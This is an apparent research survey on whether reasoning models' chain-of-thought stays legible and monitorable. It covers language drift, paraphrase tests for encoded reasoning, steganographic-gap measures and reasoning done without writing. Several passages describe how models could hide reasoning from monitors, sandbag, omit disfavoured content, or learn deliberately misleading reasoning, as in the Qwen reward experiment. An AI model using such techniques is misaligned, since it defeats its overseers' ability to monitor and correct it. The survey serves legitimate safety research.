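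Repeated strings of this kind are easier to explain as leftover habits. When an attempt succeeds, reinforcement learning makes everything in it somewhat more likely, including parts that did not help. If a model repeats a word after a good step, it may learn the repetition along with the step. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who keeps wearing the socks from a winning match. Commenters on the post quoted Meta's report on its Code World Model. In that report, gibberish usually earned lower rewards and declined early in training, but it could increase later when some attempts containing it succeeded.

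In the same discussion, Jose and Schoen proposed a compromise in which the words add no content but the model has come to rely on them, perhaps because each extra token gives it another round of computation. Removing the words would then lower accuracy slightly, even though they have no hidden meaning to decode.

Little evidence suggests that o3 uses its odd vocabulary to hide anything. When solving science questions, o3 used the word "marinade" 8,344 times as often as it appears in ordinary human text, compared with 6,943 times as often in alignment tests. A model using the word to hide its reasoning from people should use it more in the alignment tests, where people are more likely to be checking. This comparison covers only one word in one model, so it can't rule out deliberate disguise elsewhere.

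A lack of pressure towards ordinary language explains why nothing stops these changes, but not why particular words change. The gradual shift in "watchers" and "scoreboard" fits this explanation, but it also fits the idea that o3 found short names for concepts it often needed. Under either explanation the words have meanings, so a translator's task is much the same. The explanations differ on whether replacing the words with plain English would make the model less effective.

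Safety training may have caused the most unreadable parts of o3's text. Schoen reports that long repeated strings were far less common in transcripts from before that stage, which surprised him. OpenAI's safety training included supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text, and the second theorem gives a finite limit on drift for this kind of training. That is consistent with Schoen's report, because text can become less readable while drift stays below the limit.

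The words "watchers" and "scoreboard" are worth translating because they acquired new meanings during capabilities training. The repeated strings mostly appeared later and may be filler.

### When the server is at fault

Some apparent drift may have nothing to do with training. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) repeated part of Jose's experiment with DeepSeek-R1, keeping his code and settings but changing the company that hosted the model. Jose had accessed the model through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts, and his requests for this experiment had gone to Targon. nostalgebraist used Novita instead. Both runs drew three responses to each of 100 science questions.

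| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Responses scoring 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No response from Novita scored above 5. On the questions where Targon's text was least legible, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Both hosts apparently used the same compressed format for the model's weights, so the difference is more likely due to a faulty setup at Targon than to a better version of R1 at Novita.

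Jose found this "pretty convincing" and accepted that his paper did not adequately support some of its claims. The strange R1 fragments about bromobenzene are therefore poor evidence of language drift, and trying to translate them would probably be pointless. The deletion test used QwQ rather than R1. Jose thinks its results depend less on the host, but he isn't confident of this.

### Whether readable reasoning costs performance

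Sullivan and Koller support their claim about the trade-off with the theorem and two earlier results. In one, R1 became slightly less accurate when DeepSeek rewarded it for staying in one language. This is direct evidence of a trade-off, but the reward targeted mixed languages rather than private meanings. Sullivan and Koller also doubt whether mixing languages is genuine drift, since bilingual people do it.

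The other is Jose's deletion test. It doesn't compare illegible reasoning with a legible alternative, so even a large drop in accuracy wouldn't show that plain language is less effective. Jose concludes from the weak correlation between legibility and accuracy that illegible reasoning may not be significantly more effective.

In online debates during spring 2026, people who doubted that keeping reasoning readable hurts performance pointed to Anthropic's Claude models, which performed as well as OpenAI's models or better while reasoning in text much closer to ordinary English. Models from several other companies had also overtaken o3 without their reasoning becoming as strange. If strong performance required a private language, the most capable models should have had the strangest reasoning text, but they didn't.

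Critics replied that training had shaped Claude's readable text, so it was not a natural result of reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview accidentally exposed its reasoning to the system that evaluated it. This was at least the second such incident. Even without direct pressure, a new model could inherit a readable style by learning from an older model's reasoning text.

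The reply weakens Claude as evidence that models stay readable by default. It doesn't show that keeping a model's text readable greatly reduces its capability, because a strong model trained to stay readable could also exist if the reduction were small. The sceptics' comparison can't settle the size of the reduction either, since models from different companies differ in many other ways.

Since that debate, Anthropic has published the card-puzzle text from Mythos 5, which shows that the language of Claude models can drift too. Anthropic doesn't say whether plainer text would have lowered the model's score on the puzzle.

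Pressure on reasoning text can also make it less trustworthy. Redwood Research argues that the accidental exposure reduces confidence that the reasoning reflects any intention to misbehave. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to leave out what an evaluator would dislike. The text would then be readable but no longer a good guide to the model's behaviour, and a translator could not recover the omitted reasoning.

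A direct test would train copies of one model on the same difficult task, with and without a reward for plain wording. Researchers could compare the copies' accuracy and legibility, and check how well readers can predict each copy's behaviour from its reasoning. If the copy rewarded for plain wording were just as accurate but its reasoning predicted its behaviour less well, the reward would have made the model harder to monitor.

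## Paraphrase and retraining tests on reasoning text

Encoded reasoning is reasoning text that carries information the model uses but an ordinary reader doesn't see. Anthropic's system cards give the example of a model that uses a bulleted list in one situation and a numbered list in another, then relies on that difference later in its reasoning. Such text can be easy to read and contain no odd-looking words, so a reader has no obvious place to start decoding.

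Researchers use the paraphrase test to look for encoded reasoning. They reword a model's reasoning without changing its visible meaning, then check whether the model answers as accurately with the new version as with the original. If accuracy falls, the original wording probably carried something besides its visible meaning. If accuracy holds, the model apparently didn't need anything the rewording removed.

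### Two early versions

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) reported an early paraphrase test. A second language model reworded the beginning of a chain of thought, and the original model continued from the reworded text. Accuracy stayed close to its original level on almost all tasks, so the exact phrasing didn't seem to explain why written reasoning helped. But the tested model had not gone through the long reinforcement learning used to train later reasoning models, so it had little opportunity to develop a code in its phrasing.

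Also in 2023, Roger and Greenblatt studied rewording as a defence. They first showed that a model can learn to benefit from hidden reasoning. The task was to give the answer that a particular user would favour. One model wrote out its reasoning about the user, another began with a harmless-looking introduction that carried the same information, and a third began with a random introduction. On 1,000 new examples, only the first two gave the favoured answer reasonably accurately.

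Roger and Greenblatt then built their own codes and measured how much hidden information survived rewording. Under the right conditions, rewording limited even their best codes to no more than 3 bits per kilobyte of text. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a kilobyte is roughly 170 words. A short answer could therefore hide very little, but a modern reasoning model can write 100 kilobytes on one problem, which could carry 300 bits at the same rate.

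### Retraining on reworded text

Rewording a model's text while it is still reasoning can lower its accuracy even if the text never contained a hidden code, because the model has to continue from a style it would not have written itself. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Roger, 2025) reports an exploratory experiment of this kind, in which just asking the model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, with no rewording, lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems by 7 points.

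Roger's alternative, paraphrase-and-distill, trains a model on the reworded text, so that it learns to reason in the new style from the start. The test has four steps:

1. Collect reasoning texts that led to correct answers, from a model that has already learned to reason through reinforcement learning.
2. Have another language model reword each text.
3. Make two copies of the base model. Train one copy to imitate the original texts and the other to imitate the reworded ones.
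4. Give both copies new problems. Each copy writes its own reasoning and its own answer, and the researcher compares their accuracy.

The copy trained on the original texts may learn any useful code they contain, but the copy trained on the reworded texts cannot if the rewording removed that code. Each copy writes in the style it was trained on, so neither faces an unfamiliar style during the final test.

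The comparison is informative only if the copy trained on the original texts performs nearly as well as the model that wrote them. If it does much worse, it may have had too little training to learn a code, in which case the two copies would score alike even if the texts contained one. In Roger's experiment, the copy trained on the original texts did only slightly worse than the model that wrote them.

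### Four explanations for two results

The comparison can be hard to interpret. In an example with invented accuracies, a base model gets 30% of problems right when it answers immediately and 80% after training on the original reasoning texts.

| What is really happening | Trained on original text | Trained on reworded text |
|---|---|---|
| There is no code, and the rewording keeps all the content | 80% | 79% |
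| There is a code, and the rewording removes it | 80% | 65% |
| There is no code, but the rewording loses some of the content | 80% | 65% |
| There is a code, and the rewording leaves it in place | 80% | 79% |

Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a clean result from a miss, since both give 79%, or a true positive from a false alarm, since both give 65%.

False alarms are the easier problem. If the rewording model condenses the solution to the problem about Walt's walks and leaves out the two-day total of 28, a copy trained on many such texts will learn to skip steps and make more mistakes. A researcher can compare the two versions, restore any missing steps and train again. If accuracy returns to 80%, the missing steps caused the drop, rather than the loss of a hidden code.

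An unusual style can also cause a false alarm, because a base model has more trouble learning a style it has rarely seen. Roger tried to prevent this by telling the rewording model to use very common formatting, with English sentences and standard math typesetting notation.

A miss is harder to catch because nothing in the result looks wrong. The researcher can repeat the test with other rewording models or stricter instructions, but this helps only if one of them happens to remove the signal.

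### The first results on a reasoning model

Roger ran the test on an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. He collected 10,000 correct reasoning texts on mathematics and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword them. He removed both versions of a text from the training data if the reworded one was more than about 25% longer or shorter than the original, which happened with roughly a tenth of the texts. He trained one copy of the model on the originals and another on the reworded texts. Each copy then gave 1,500 answers to questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and their scores were very close. Roger concluded that encoded reasoning plays no significant role in this model's performance on MATH.

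Two other copies served as baselines. One learned to answer without any reasoning, and the other learned to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, which gives a model extra tokens but no useful content. Both did poorly, so the visible reasoning helped for some reason other than the extra computation. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning text is mostly filler, at least for this model and these problems.

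The published examples show how much the rewording changed the meaning of the reasoning. In one, the model has to find csc 330°, the reciprocal of the sine of 330°. It reaches the correct answer, −2, and then writes that it wants to double-check. The reworded text has "This is wrong" at that point. A copy trained on such texts learned to make the same kind of error. It correctly found that the sine was −1/2, then declared the result wrong and gave a false reason.

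The rewording changed the visible meaning by turning doubts into claims of error, but accuracy barely changed. Some of the visible content evidently matters little for getting the right answer. Most of the equations stayed almost the same, so the test mainly concerns what the surrounding words and layout might carry.

In one variation, Roger cut the texts into chunks and reworded each chunk separately, which gave slightly lower accuracy. This could be weak evidence of a code, but the chunked texts also had a less consistent style, and Roger had not filtered them by length. Smaller base models scored much lower than the Claude 3.7 Sonnet base model overall, but again did about as well with reworded texts as with originals.

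Roger also deleted words at random from the texts before training one of the smaller models. Removing 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and removing 20% lowered it a lot. Deletion would disrupt ordinary reasoning as well as a fragile code, and he considers the result ambiguous. Deleting words did about as much damage to the reworded texts as to the originals. If the originals had contained a fragile code that the rewording removed, deletion should have damaged them more.

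### How much a small gap could hide

"Very close" still leaves room for some encoded reasoning, particularly if the rewording removed only part of it. In the online discussion of *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Roger gave a rough upper limit. In symbols, his estimate is

h ≤ g / r

Here g is the accuracy gap between the two copies, r is the share of the hidden signal that rewording removes, and h is the accuracy the model gains from encoded reasoning. Roger thought rewording must have broken at least 20% of any link between the form of the text and later reasoning, which makes r at least 0.2. That limited h to about 7 percentage points, which implies a gap of about 1.4 points. Reasoning as a whole raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so encoded reasoning could account for only a small part of the benefit.

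By the same formula, a small gap would change this conclusion. Roger wrote that a gap of about 5 points on a new model would make him very concerned. Dividing 5 by 0.2 gives 25 points, half of a 50-point benefit.

The estimate depends on the 20% figure, which is a judgement based on reading the paraphrases rather than a measurement. It also assumes that losing a fifth of a signal removes a fifth of its benefit. A signal with some redundancy could lose a fifth of its parts and still work perfectly, in which case the gap would be zero however much the model depended on the signal.

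Roger also noted that a small amount of visible reasoning might account for most of the 50-point benefit. If so, the accuracy figures would be weak evidence about whether the model could hide the rest of its reasoning, which is what he most wants to know.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic has since used the test in safety assessments of new models to rule out encoded content. The table compares three of these evaluations with the original experiment.

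| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning texts | 10,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 | 9,000 |
| Rewording model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Test problems | MATH | AIME 2025 | AIME 2025 | Internal mathematics benchmark |
| Answers | 1,500 in total | 16 per question | 16 per question | 16 per question |
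| Accuracy of the two copies | Very close | Very similar | Very similar | Very similar |

Anthropic concluded that most of the information Opus 4.5 uses from its reasoning on mathematics is "very likely" understandable to people. The copy trained on the original texts did slightly worse than the model that wrote them. Anthropic suggests that this may be because the training data kept each reply's final boxed answer but not the explanation around it.

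For Opus 4.6, Anthropic switched to a newer rewording model with new instructions, because the earlier model more often repeated large chunks of the original text. A repeated chunk keeps any hidden code it contains, so the earlier results are weaker evidence than the Opus 4.6 result. Anthropic reached the same conclusion as before but called it "likely" rather than "very likely".

The April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview reports the most recent of the three evaluations. Anthropic found the model's reasoning consistently understandable and written in the same ordinary language as its replies, and tested whether anything was hidden beneath that language. As with Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged that people can likely understand most of the information the model uses on mathematics tasks. It added that a model without encoded reasoning may still leave out things a monitor would need to know.

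The 2025 AIME, an American competition for school students, had 30 questions, so 16 answers per question gives 480 answers for each copy. If both copies scored around 80% and each answer were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them would be about 5 points, as large as the gap that would worry Roger. Giving both copies the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise. But "very similar" scores on AIME don't rule out a small gap, and under Roger's 20% assumption a small gap could reflect a larger contribution. Repeating the test on a few thousand different problems would give a much tighter limit.

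All three evaluations used texts from before the end of training because the test takes a lot of resources. Anthropic argues that encoded reasoning would emerge gradually and that most of the reinforcement learning had already taken place. This is reasonable, but the later model Mythos 5 wrote its most extreme card-puzzle text near the end of training. Although that text was openly strange rather than encoded, it shows that reasoning text can still change a good deal late in training.

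Roger chose mathematics because written reasoning helps a great deal there and because developers do so much reinforcement learning on it. If that training encourages a more efficient language than English, mathematics is a likely place to find it. The choice also limits the conclusion, because training on mathematics problems puts little pressure on a model to hide its reasoning. A commenter raised the case of a model penalised for revealing in its reasoning that it was cheating on a programming task, and Roger agreed that a model trained against a strong monitor would be more interesting to study than one trained on mathematics.

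Anthropic tries to avoid putting such pressure on reasoning text, with mixed success. Reinforcement learning for Opus 4.5 did not reward or penalise the model based on its reasoning. For Opus 4.6, a technical error let the reasoning influence the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, all involving requests for long reports on misuse-related topics. The exposure that Redwood Research criticised in Mythos Preview's training was far more widespread. A mathematics test is a poor way to find out whether such exposure taught a model to disguise its reasoning about other subjects.

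The system cards for the next two Mythos models have no comparable section. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and its card instead has a section on how well a monitor can use the model's reasoning. The September card for Mythos 5.1 has one on how well the model can control what it writes in its reasoning. The published results on encoded content therefore cover Claude models with ordinary-looking reasoning but not Mythos 5, whose reasoning is denser and contains more jargon.

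### Signals that survive rewording

The most general objection to the test is that rewording doesn't reliably remove every kind of hidden signal. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, compare several ways of detecting hidden content and classify Roger's test as unable to detect signals that resist paraphrasing. They also credit it with examining how the text affects a model's performance rather than how it looks, requiring no sample of text known to be free of hidden content, and being able to detect hidden content in text that is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary text.

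A rewording model has to keep a text's visible meaning while changing some of its other features. This removes a signal only if the signal depends entirely on the features that change. Roger calls the kind that survives semantic encoded reasoning and says he worries about it more. He guesses that current models use as little of it as they do of the kind that rewording removes, but his experiment doesn't test this.

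A signal can also survive when the rewording model changes a feature too consistently. If it always swapped bulleted and numbered lists, the difference between them would remain, and a copy could learn the reversed version. To avoid this, Roger told the rewording model to standardise the text, which would turn all lists into the same type, and used settings that make its choices partly random. He thinks the examples show that both measures worked to a considerable extent, though he accepts that nobody knows how completely.

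The rewording models in all these tests were also Claude models. One commenter suggested that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have learned the same code as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and kept it intact. Roger said this would surprise him very much but agreed it would be useful to try other rewording models. He had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly because it was hard to get the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to reword long texts at all.

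Another commenter described how reasoning could mislead without containing a hidden code. Suppose a model strongly favors a certain answer and is just as strongly inclined not to state its real reason. It might write a respectable argument for the answer it was already going to give, much as people do when they defend a decision made on other grounds. Rewording the text would preserve the argument and leave accuracy unchanged, and a reader would still get the wrong explanation.

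The test also detects only information that helps the model solve the problems it is tested on. Removing a hidden message about something else from the text would not change accuracy on mathematics.

### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't rely on rewording. They compare how much the same text helps two models. The receiver may know the code, and the sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. For each of them, the usable information in a text Z is the improvement that Z makes possible:

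I = U(with Z) − U(without Z)

U is the best score that a model of that kind can achieve on the task, such as its accuracy. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two improvements:

Δ = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that each model solves 40% of the problems without the reasoning text. With the text, the receiver solves 90% and the sentinel 75%. The text raises the receiver's score by 50 points and the sentinel's by 35, a gap of 15 points. Dividing this gap by the receiver's 50-point gain gives 0.3, so the sentinel misses 30% of the benefit that the receiver gets from the text.

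This comparison leaves the text unchanged, so it can detect a signal that survives any rewording. In controlled experiments, Anwar and colleagues found that the gap varied systematically with how strong the encoding was and how capable the monitoring model was.

The test's weak point is the choice of sentinel. If the sentinel has learned the same code, the test will show no gap, which is a real risk when both models come from the same developer. A gap can also appear without any code if the sentinel is worse at the subject. For example, a model that had never encountered FreeCell would get little from the card-puzzle notation, while Mythos 5 might get a lot, so the gap would come from unfamiliar shorthand rather than hidden content.

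Testing with several sentinels of different abilities and backgrounds would help. If the gap vanished once a sentinel received the rules of the game, the text would probably only be specialised. If the gap remained for every capable sentinel, a private code would be a more plausible explanation.

### Detection without translation

Researchers could not learn what the hidden content means from even a convincing positive result on the paraphrase test, because the test measures only a difference between two accuracies. If accuracy fell from 80% to 65%, they would know that the original wording helped with some problems, but not whether it carried intermediate results, a plan or a record of failed approaches.

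To narrow down where the signal is, researchers could change only the layout in one set of training texts, only the connecting phrases in another and only the order of the sentences in a third, then see which change lowers accuracy. This would show where the code is but not what it means. To find its meaning, they would need to relate the feature to something else they know, such as the next step in the solution or the model's hidden states, then test that interpretation by changing the feature and predicting what the model does. They would not have an answer key like the one Fang and Marks had for their cipher.

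A clean result is useful because, if it is correct, there is nothing important to translate, and a person who reads the ordinary meaning of the text gets most of what the model uses for that task. But the test doesn't directly show that people can understand the content. It measures whether the useful information survives rewording by another language model, which may preserve something that a person would misread.

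For example, in the dog-grooming problem, a small Llama model wrote "the cost of the dog" when it meant the cost of grooming the dog. A rewording model that took the phrase literally might change it to "the price of the pet" throughout. A copy of the Llama model trained on many such texts could learn from context that "the price of the pet" means a grooming fee, and it would do as well as a copy trained on the originals. The test would detect no problem, although a person would misunderstand both versions.

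### Openly strange text

Encoded reasoning that looks like ordinary English is easy to reword, but text full of "disclaim" and "overshadow" is harder, because a rewording model has to interpret a sentence before it can express the same meaning differently. If it can't interpret the sentence, each of its few options spoils the test in a different way.

| What the rewording model does with an odd word | Likely effect on the test |
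|---|---|
| Copies it | The word keeps whatever function it had, so the result looks clean |
| Replaces it with the same ordinary word every time | The copy can learn the new word's private meaning, so the result looks clean |
| Guesses a different meaning each time | Useful content may disappear, which lowers accuracy |
| Deletes it | The test becomes a deletion test like Jose's, with similar problems of interpretation |

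In the first two cases, the researcher may conclude that the text is readable when it isn't. In the last two, a fall in accuracy could mean that the odd words mattered or that the rewording was poor. Poor rewording is a realistic possibility, because when Jose asked an older Claude model to explain an illegible passage, its reply expressed only confusion.

Dense shorthand is easier to handle. A rewording model with knowledge of FreeCell could expand the card-puzzle notation into full sentences. A researcher could then train one copy of a model on the shorthand and another on the expanded text, and compare their puzzle scores. Similar scores would suggest that the expansion kept what matters for solving the puzzle. Lower scores from the copy trained on expanded text would be harder to interpret, because that text is much longer and a model can lose track of long text.

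The same method may not reliably check a proposed dictionary of private words, because a wrong dictionary might also pass. A researcher could replace "watchers" with "human overseers" throughout the training texts and see whether accuracy holds. But accuracy might also hold if "bananas" replaced "watchers" everywhere, because a copy trained on thousands of texts could learn what "bananas" stands for, just as it could learn the price of the pet.

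The check might be more sensitive with less training. A base model has already learned about human overseers from its training data, so it should learn from correctly translated texts faster than from texts about bananas. The researcher could train copies on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples and see whether the proposed translation outperforms deliberately wrong ones when there are fewer examples. No published Claude evaluation includes this test.

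Another option is to reword the text while the original model is still reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did. The model would then have no chance to learn new meanings for the replacement words. If it did as well with "human overseers" as with "watchers", but worse with "bananas", that would be good evidence for the translation. However, interruptions alone can lower accuracy, which is why Roger chose retraining. He suggested first training the model on texts in which some chunks are already reworded, so that it gets used to the interruptions. A commenter proposed a simpler control, in which the model gets part of its own reasoning in one run and a summary of the same part in another. Plotting accuracy against the amount supplied would show whether the two versions help equally.

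## Measuring reasoning that never reaches the text

A perfect translation of a model's reasoning text would recover everything the model wrote, but the model may have worked out much more than that. The paraphrase test can't detect this unwritten reasoning, because rewording can only remove information that was in the text. Researchers can instead ask a model to answer without writing any reasoning, or look for the answer in its hidden states before it appears in the text.

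### How much a word and a vector can hold

Llama-3.2-1B, the base model in many of the experiments on latent thoughts, picks each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000. One token can therefore carry at most

log₂(128,000) ≈ 17 bits

The model's hidden state is a vector of 2,048 numbers. If each number takes up 16 bits, the vector could in principle hold 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits, about 1,900 times as much as the token.

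Both figures are upper limits. A token carries 17 bits only when all 128,000 tokens are equally likely, and most text is far more predictable. The vector falls short of its limit by a much larger factor, because the last few binary digits of each number are mostly rounding error and later layers can use only content in a format they were trained to use. In the control study of Coconut and CODI, about 168 of the 2,048 directions accounted for nearly all the measured influence of CODI's latent thoughts on arithmetic. Nobody knows how many usable bits that amounts to, and researchers still dispute whether a single latent thought can hold several lines of reasoning at once.

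Bits are also an imperfect measure of reasoning. The question "What is 17 × 23?" already determines the answer, so a hidden state that encodes 391 adds no information to the question, but it saves the work of multiplying. Someone reading the text needs to know how much work the model can finish between one word and the next, which has to be measured by experiment.

### Answering without writing

No-CoT capability is what a model can solve without writing any reasoning. To measure it, a researcher switches off the model's reasoning mode, tells it to answer immediately, and discards any response that still contains reasoning. The researcher then makes the problems longer until the model gets only half of them right, and that length is the model's 50% horizon.

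*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* used short programs to measure this. Lines such as d = d + 3 and d = a + d update a variable, and the model has to give its final value. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was roughly four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next best model, and seven times that of GPT-4. These ratios don't count reasoning steps exactly, because a model can merge some lines, for example by adding a + 3 at once instead of adding 3 and then a.

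*OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, from Understanding AI, cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of doing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which came second. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference in success rates. If Fable solved half the tasks, its odds would be 1 to 1, and Astra, at 8.6 to 1, would have solved about 90%.

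If a low no-CoT score shows that a model can't plan a cyberattack without writing, then a model that succeeds in planning one has put part of the plan into its text. Schulz (2025) uses this idea to build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The developer first shows that the model has no dangerous capabilities without its chain of thought, then that a monitor can detect any dangerous capability the chain of thought makes possible.

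The first part needs an upper limit on what the model can do without writing out its reasoning, but a test only gives a lower limit. A better prompt might bring out more ability, and the model might be underperforming on purpose. Even an accurate upper limit wouldn't make the text readable, since the necessary steps could be written in private jargon. A high score also doesn't show that a model leaves its reasoning out in normal use, because it may be able to do a sum silently and still write out the steps.

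Another problem is that these tests remove the text altogether, but a model in use usually writes something. It might do some reasoning that it doesn't write down while writing about something else.

### Words that say nothing about the problem

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether text without relevant content can help a model. They switched off reasoning in 13 models and placed filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, between each question and its answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it contained no information about any of them. The prompt also included ten solved examples in the same format.

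The table shows how accurately seven of the models evaluate expressions with five to seven nested operations and multiply pairs of four-digit numbers.

| | Arithmetic: no filler | Arithmetic: filler | Multiplication: no filler | Multiplication: filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
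| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

Several models did better with filler, so a test that allows no written output can underestimate what a model can do without writing relevant reasoning. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve because it got nearly every problem right without writing anything. Selection effects may have influenced its results, though, because researchers can't insert the filler into its reply through its interface.

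The filler's role is less clear. Qwen3-235B gained nothing when the filler was counting, but a list of animal names helped it count the variables in a piece of code. Fibonacci numbers helped less. When the researchers copied hidden states from the animal run into the Fibonacci run at layers 0 to 30 of 94, they recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy. A probe also predicted the correct answer better from hidden states over the animal names than from those over the Fibonacci numbers. This suggests the model was working on the problem at those positions.

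One multiplication result, however, is evidence against hidden reasoning. Without solved examples in the prompt, some of Qwen's gain from filler remained even when the researchers prevented the filler positions from attending to the question. Those positions had no access to the problem, so the model can't have used them to work on it. The filler may have helped by changing how the model distributes its attention, which would not be hidden reasoning in any useful sense.

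Baherwani and colleagues gave the models a second task that leaves no trace in the text. The model had to multiply two numbers, but reply "N/A" if the product met a certain condition. When the condition was that the product is odd, filler raised Opus 4.5's success rate from 33.5% to 44.5% without lowering its accuracy on the other multiplications. This was the easiest condition and a fairly weak test, because a product is odd exactly when both numbers are odd, which the model could check from their last digits without multiplying. Filler made no significant difference to Opus 4.5 on two harder conditions.

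Attempts to strengthen the effect through training mostly failed. Neither reinforcement learning nor supervised fine-tuning gave Qwen a lasting benefit from filler. One experiment did produce reasoning text that would mislead a careful reader. Its reward was

R = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus the probability that the base model gets it right from the same reasoning

To score well, Qwen had to write reasoning that led it to the right answer but led the base model to a wrong one. It learned to state the correct answer early, write "wait" or "however", and then argue for a false conclusion. The trained model took the cue word as a signal to return to the first answer. Every word in such a text has its usual meaning, but a person who follows the argument to the end gets the wrong answer.

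### Answers that come before their reasons

Even when a model writes relevant reasoning, it may have worked out the answer earlier. *MicroLens* (2026), which presents a tool for reading hidden states, gives an example from Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. On a question whose answer is Canberra, vocabulary projection ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark from layer 27 of 34 onwards, well before the model wrote "Australia" in its reasoning. Someone who read only the text would think the model had found the country first and then its capital.

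*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana et al., 2026) found that a model's final answer could be decoded from its hidden states far earlier in the chain of thought than a monitor reading the text could detect it, according to a summary by Baherwani and colleagues. The paper calls such reasoning performative because the model keeps writing as if the question were still open. The rest of the text may still be useful, since the model might be checking its work and could change its answer.

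*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) measures this kind of gap in Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance. A probe read the hidden states over the question and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, and predicted whether the eventual answer would be right. Given one correct and one incorrect response chosen at random, the probe would score the correct one higher about 76% of the time. A simple classifier given only the same text would do so 64% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The hidden states therefore contained information about the outcome that this classifier didn't find in the text, though a more capable reader might have found it. The comparison is imprecise because only 45 of the 412 responses were wrong.

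Kudo and colleagues (2026) found evidence in the other direction. They trained probes to find the values of a and b in a model's hidden states on problems such as "b = 3 + 4, a = b + 2, what is a?" Before the model began to write, the probes were correct for b 51% of the time and for a 18% of the time, compared with 95 to 100% once the chain of thought was under way. The researchers concluded that models compute these values as they write.

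*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) repeated the experiment and found somewhat higher figures before the chain (64% and 32%). It also replaced the model's hidden state, either at the end of b's equation or at the last token of the question, with one from a problem where b had a different value. In 40 pairs of problems, this never changed the value of b that the model then wrote. The model restated b's equation in its text and evidently worked out the value there.

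So a model can write its reasoning after it has already reached an answer in one case, and use the text to work out the answer in another. Part of the difference may be that the Canberra question might need only a couple of remembered facts, while the arithmetic needs intermediate values. The arithmetic models that Sullivan and Koller trained also depended on their text, since replacing it with reasoning from other problems lowered the probability of their original answers. But reasoning about a different problem can mislead a model, and filler of the same length would have given a cleaner measure of how much it could do without written reasoning.

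### OpenAI's study of the whole training process

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study by Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues. According to Inc. Russia, it covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Its two proxies for monitorability are no-CoT capability, which is how capable a model is without chain-of-thought, and CoT controllability, which is how well a model can change its reasoning text when told to.

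The researchers found that pretraining and architecture affect how well a model reasons without a chain of thought. Pretraining is the general training on text that comes before any training in reasoning. Researchers track it with perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the tokens that come next. Models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought, and so do models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can instead increase controllability.

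The link with perplexity may exist because ordinary text often leaves out intermediate steps. If a web page has "17 × 23 = 391", a model can predict the 391 well only by multiplying within a single token's computation. Training that improves such predictions would also teach the model to reason without writing out the steps.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports some perplexity figures that OpenAI published separately. On OpenAI's main evaluation set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the study, expects further capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7. If the link between perplexity and no-CoT capability holds, no-CoT capability should also rise as perplexity falls.

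draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for this link and calls on other laboratories to publish the same data. The post reports a strong correlation and concludes that better perplexity leads to better silent reasoning. That may well be right, but newer models tend to improve in many ways at once, so the correlation can't show how much of the gain comes from perplexity itself.

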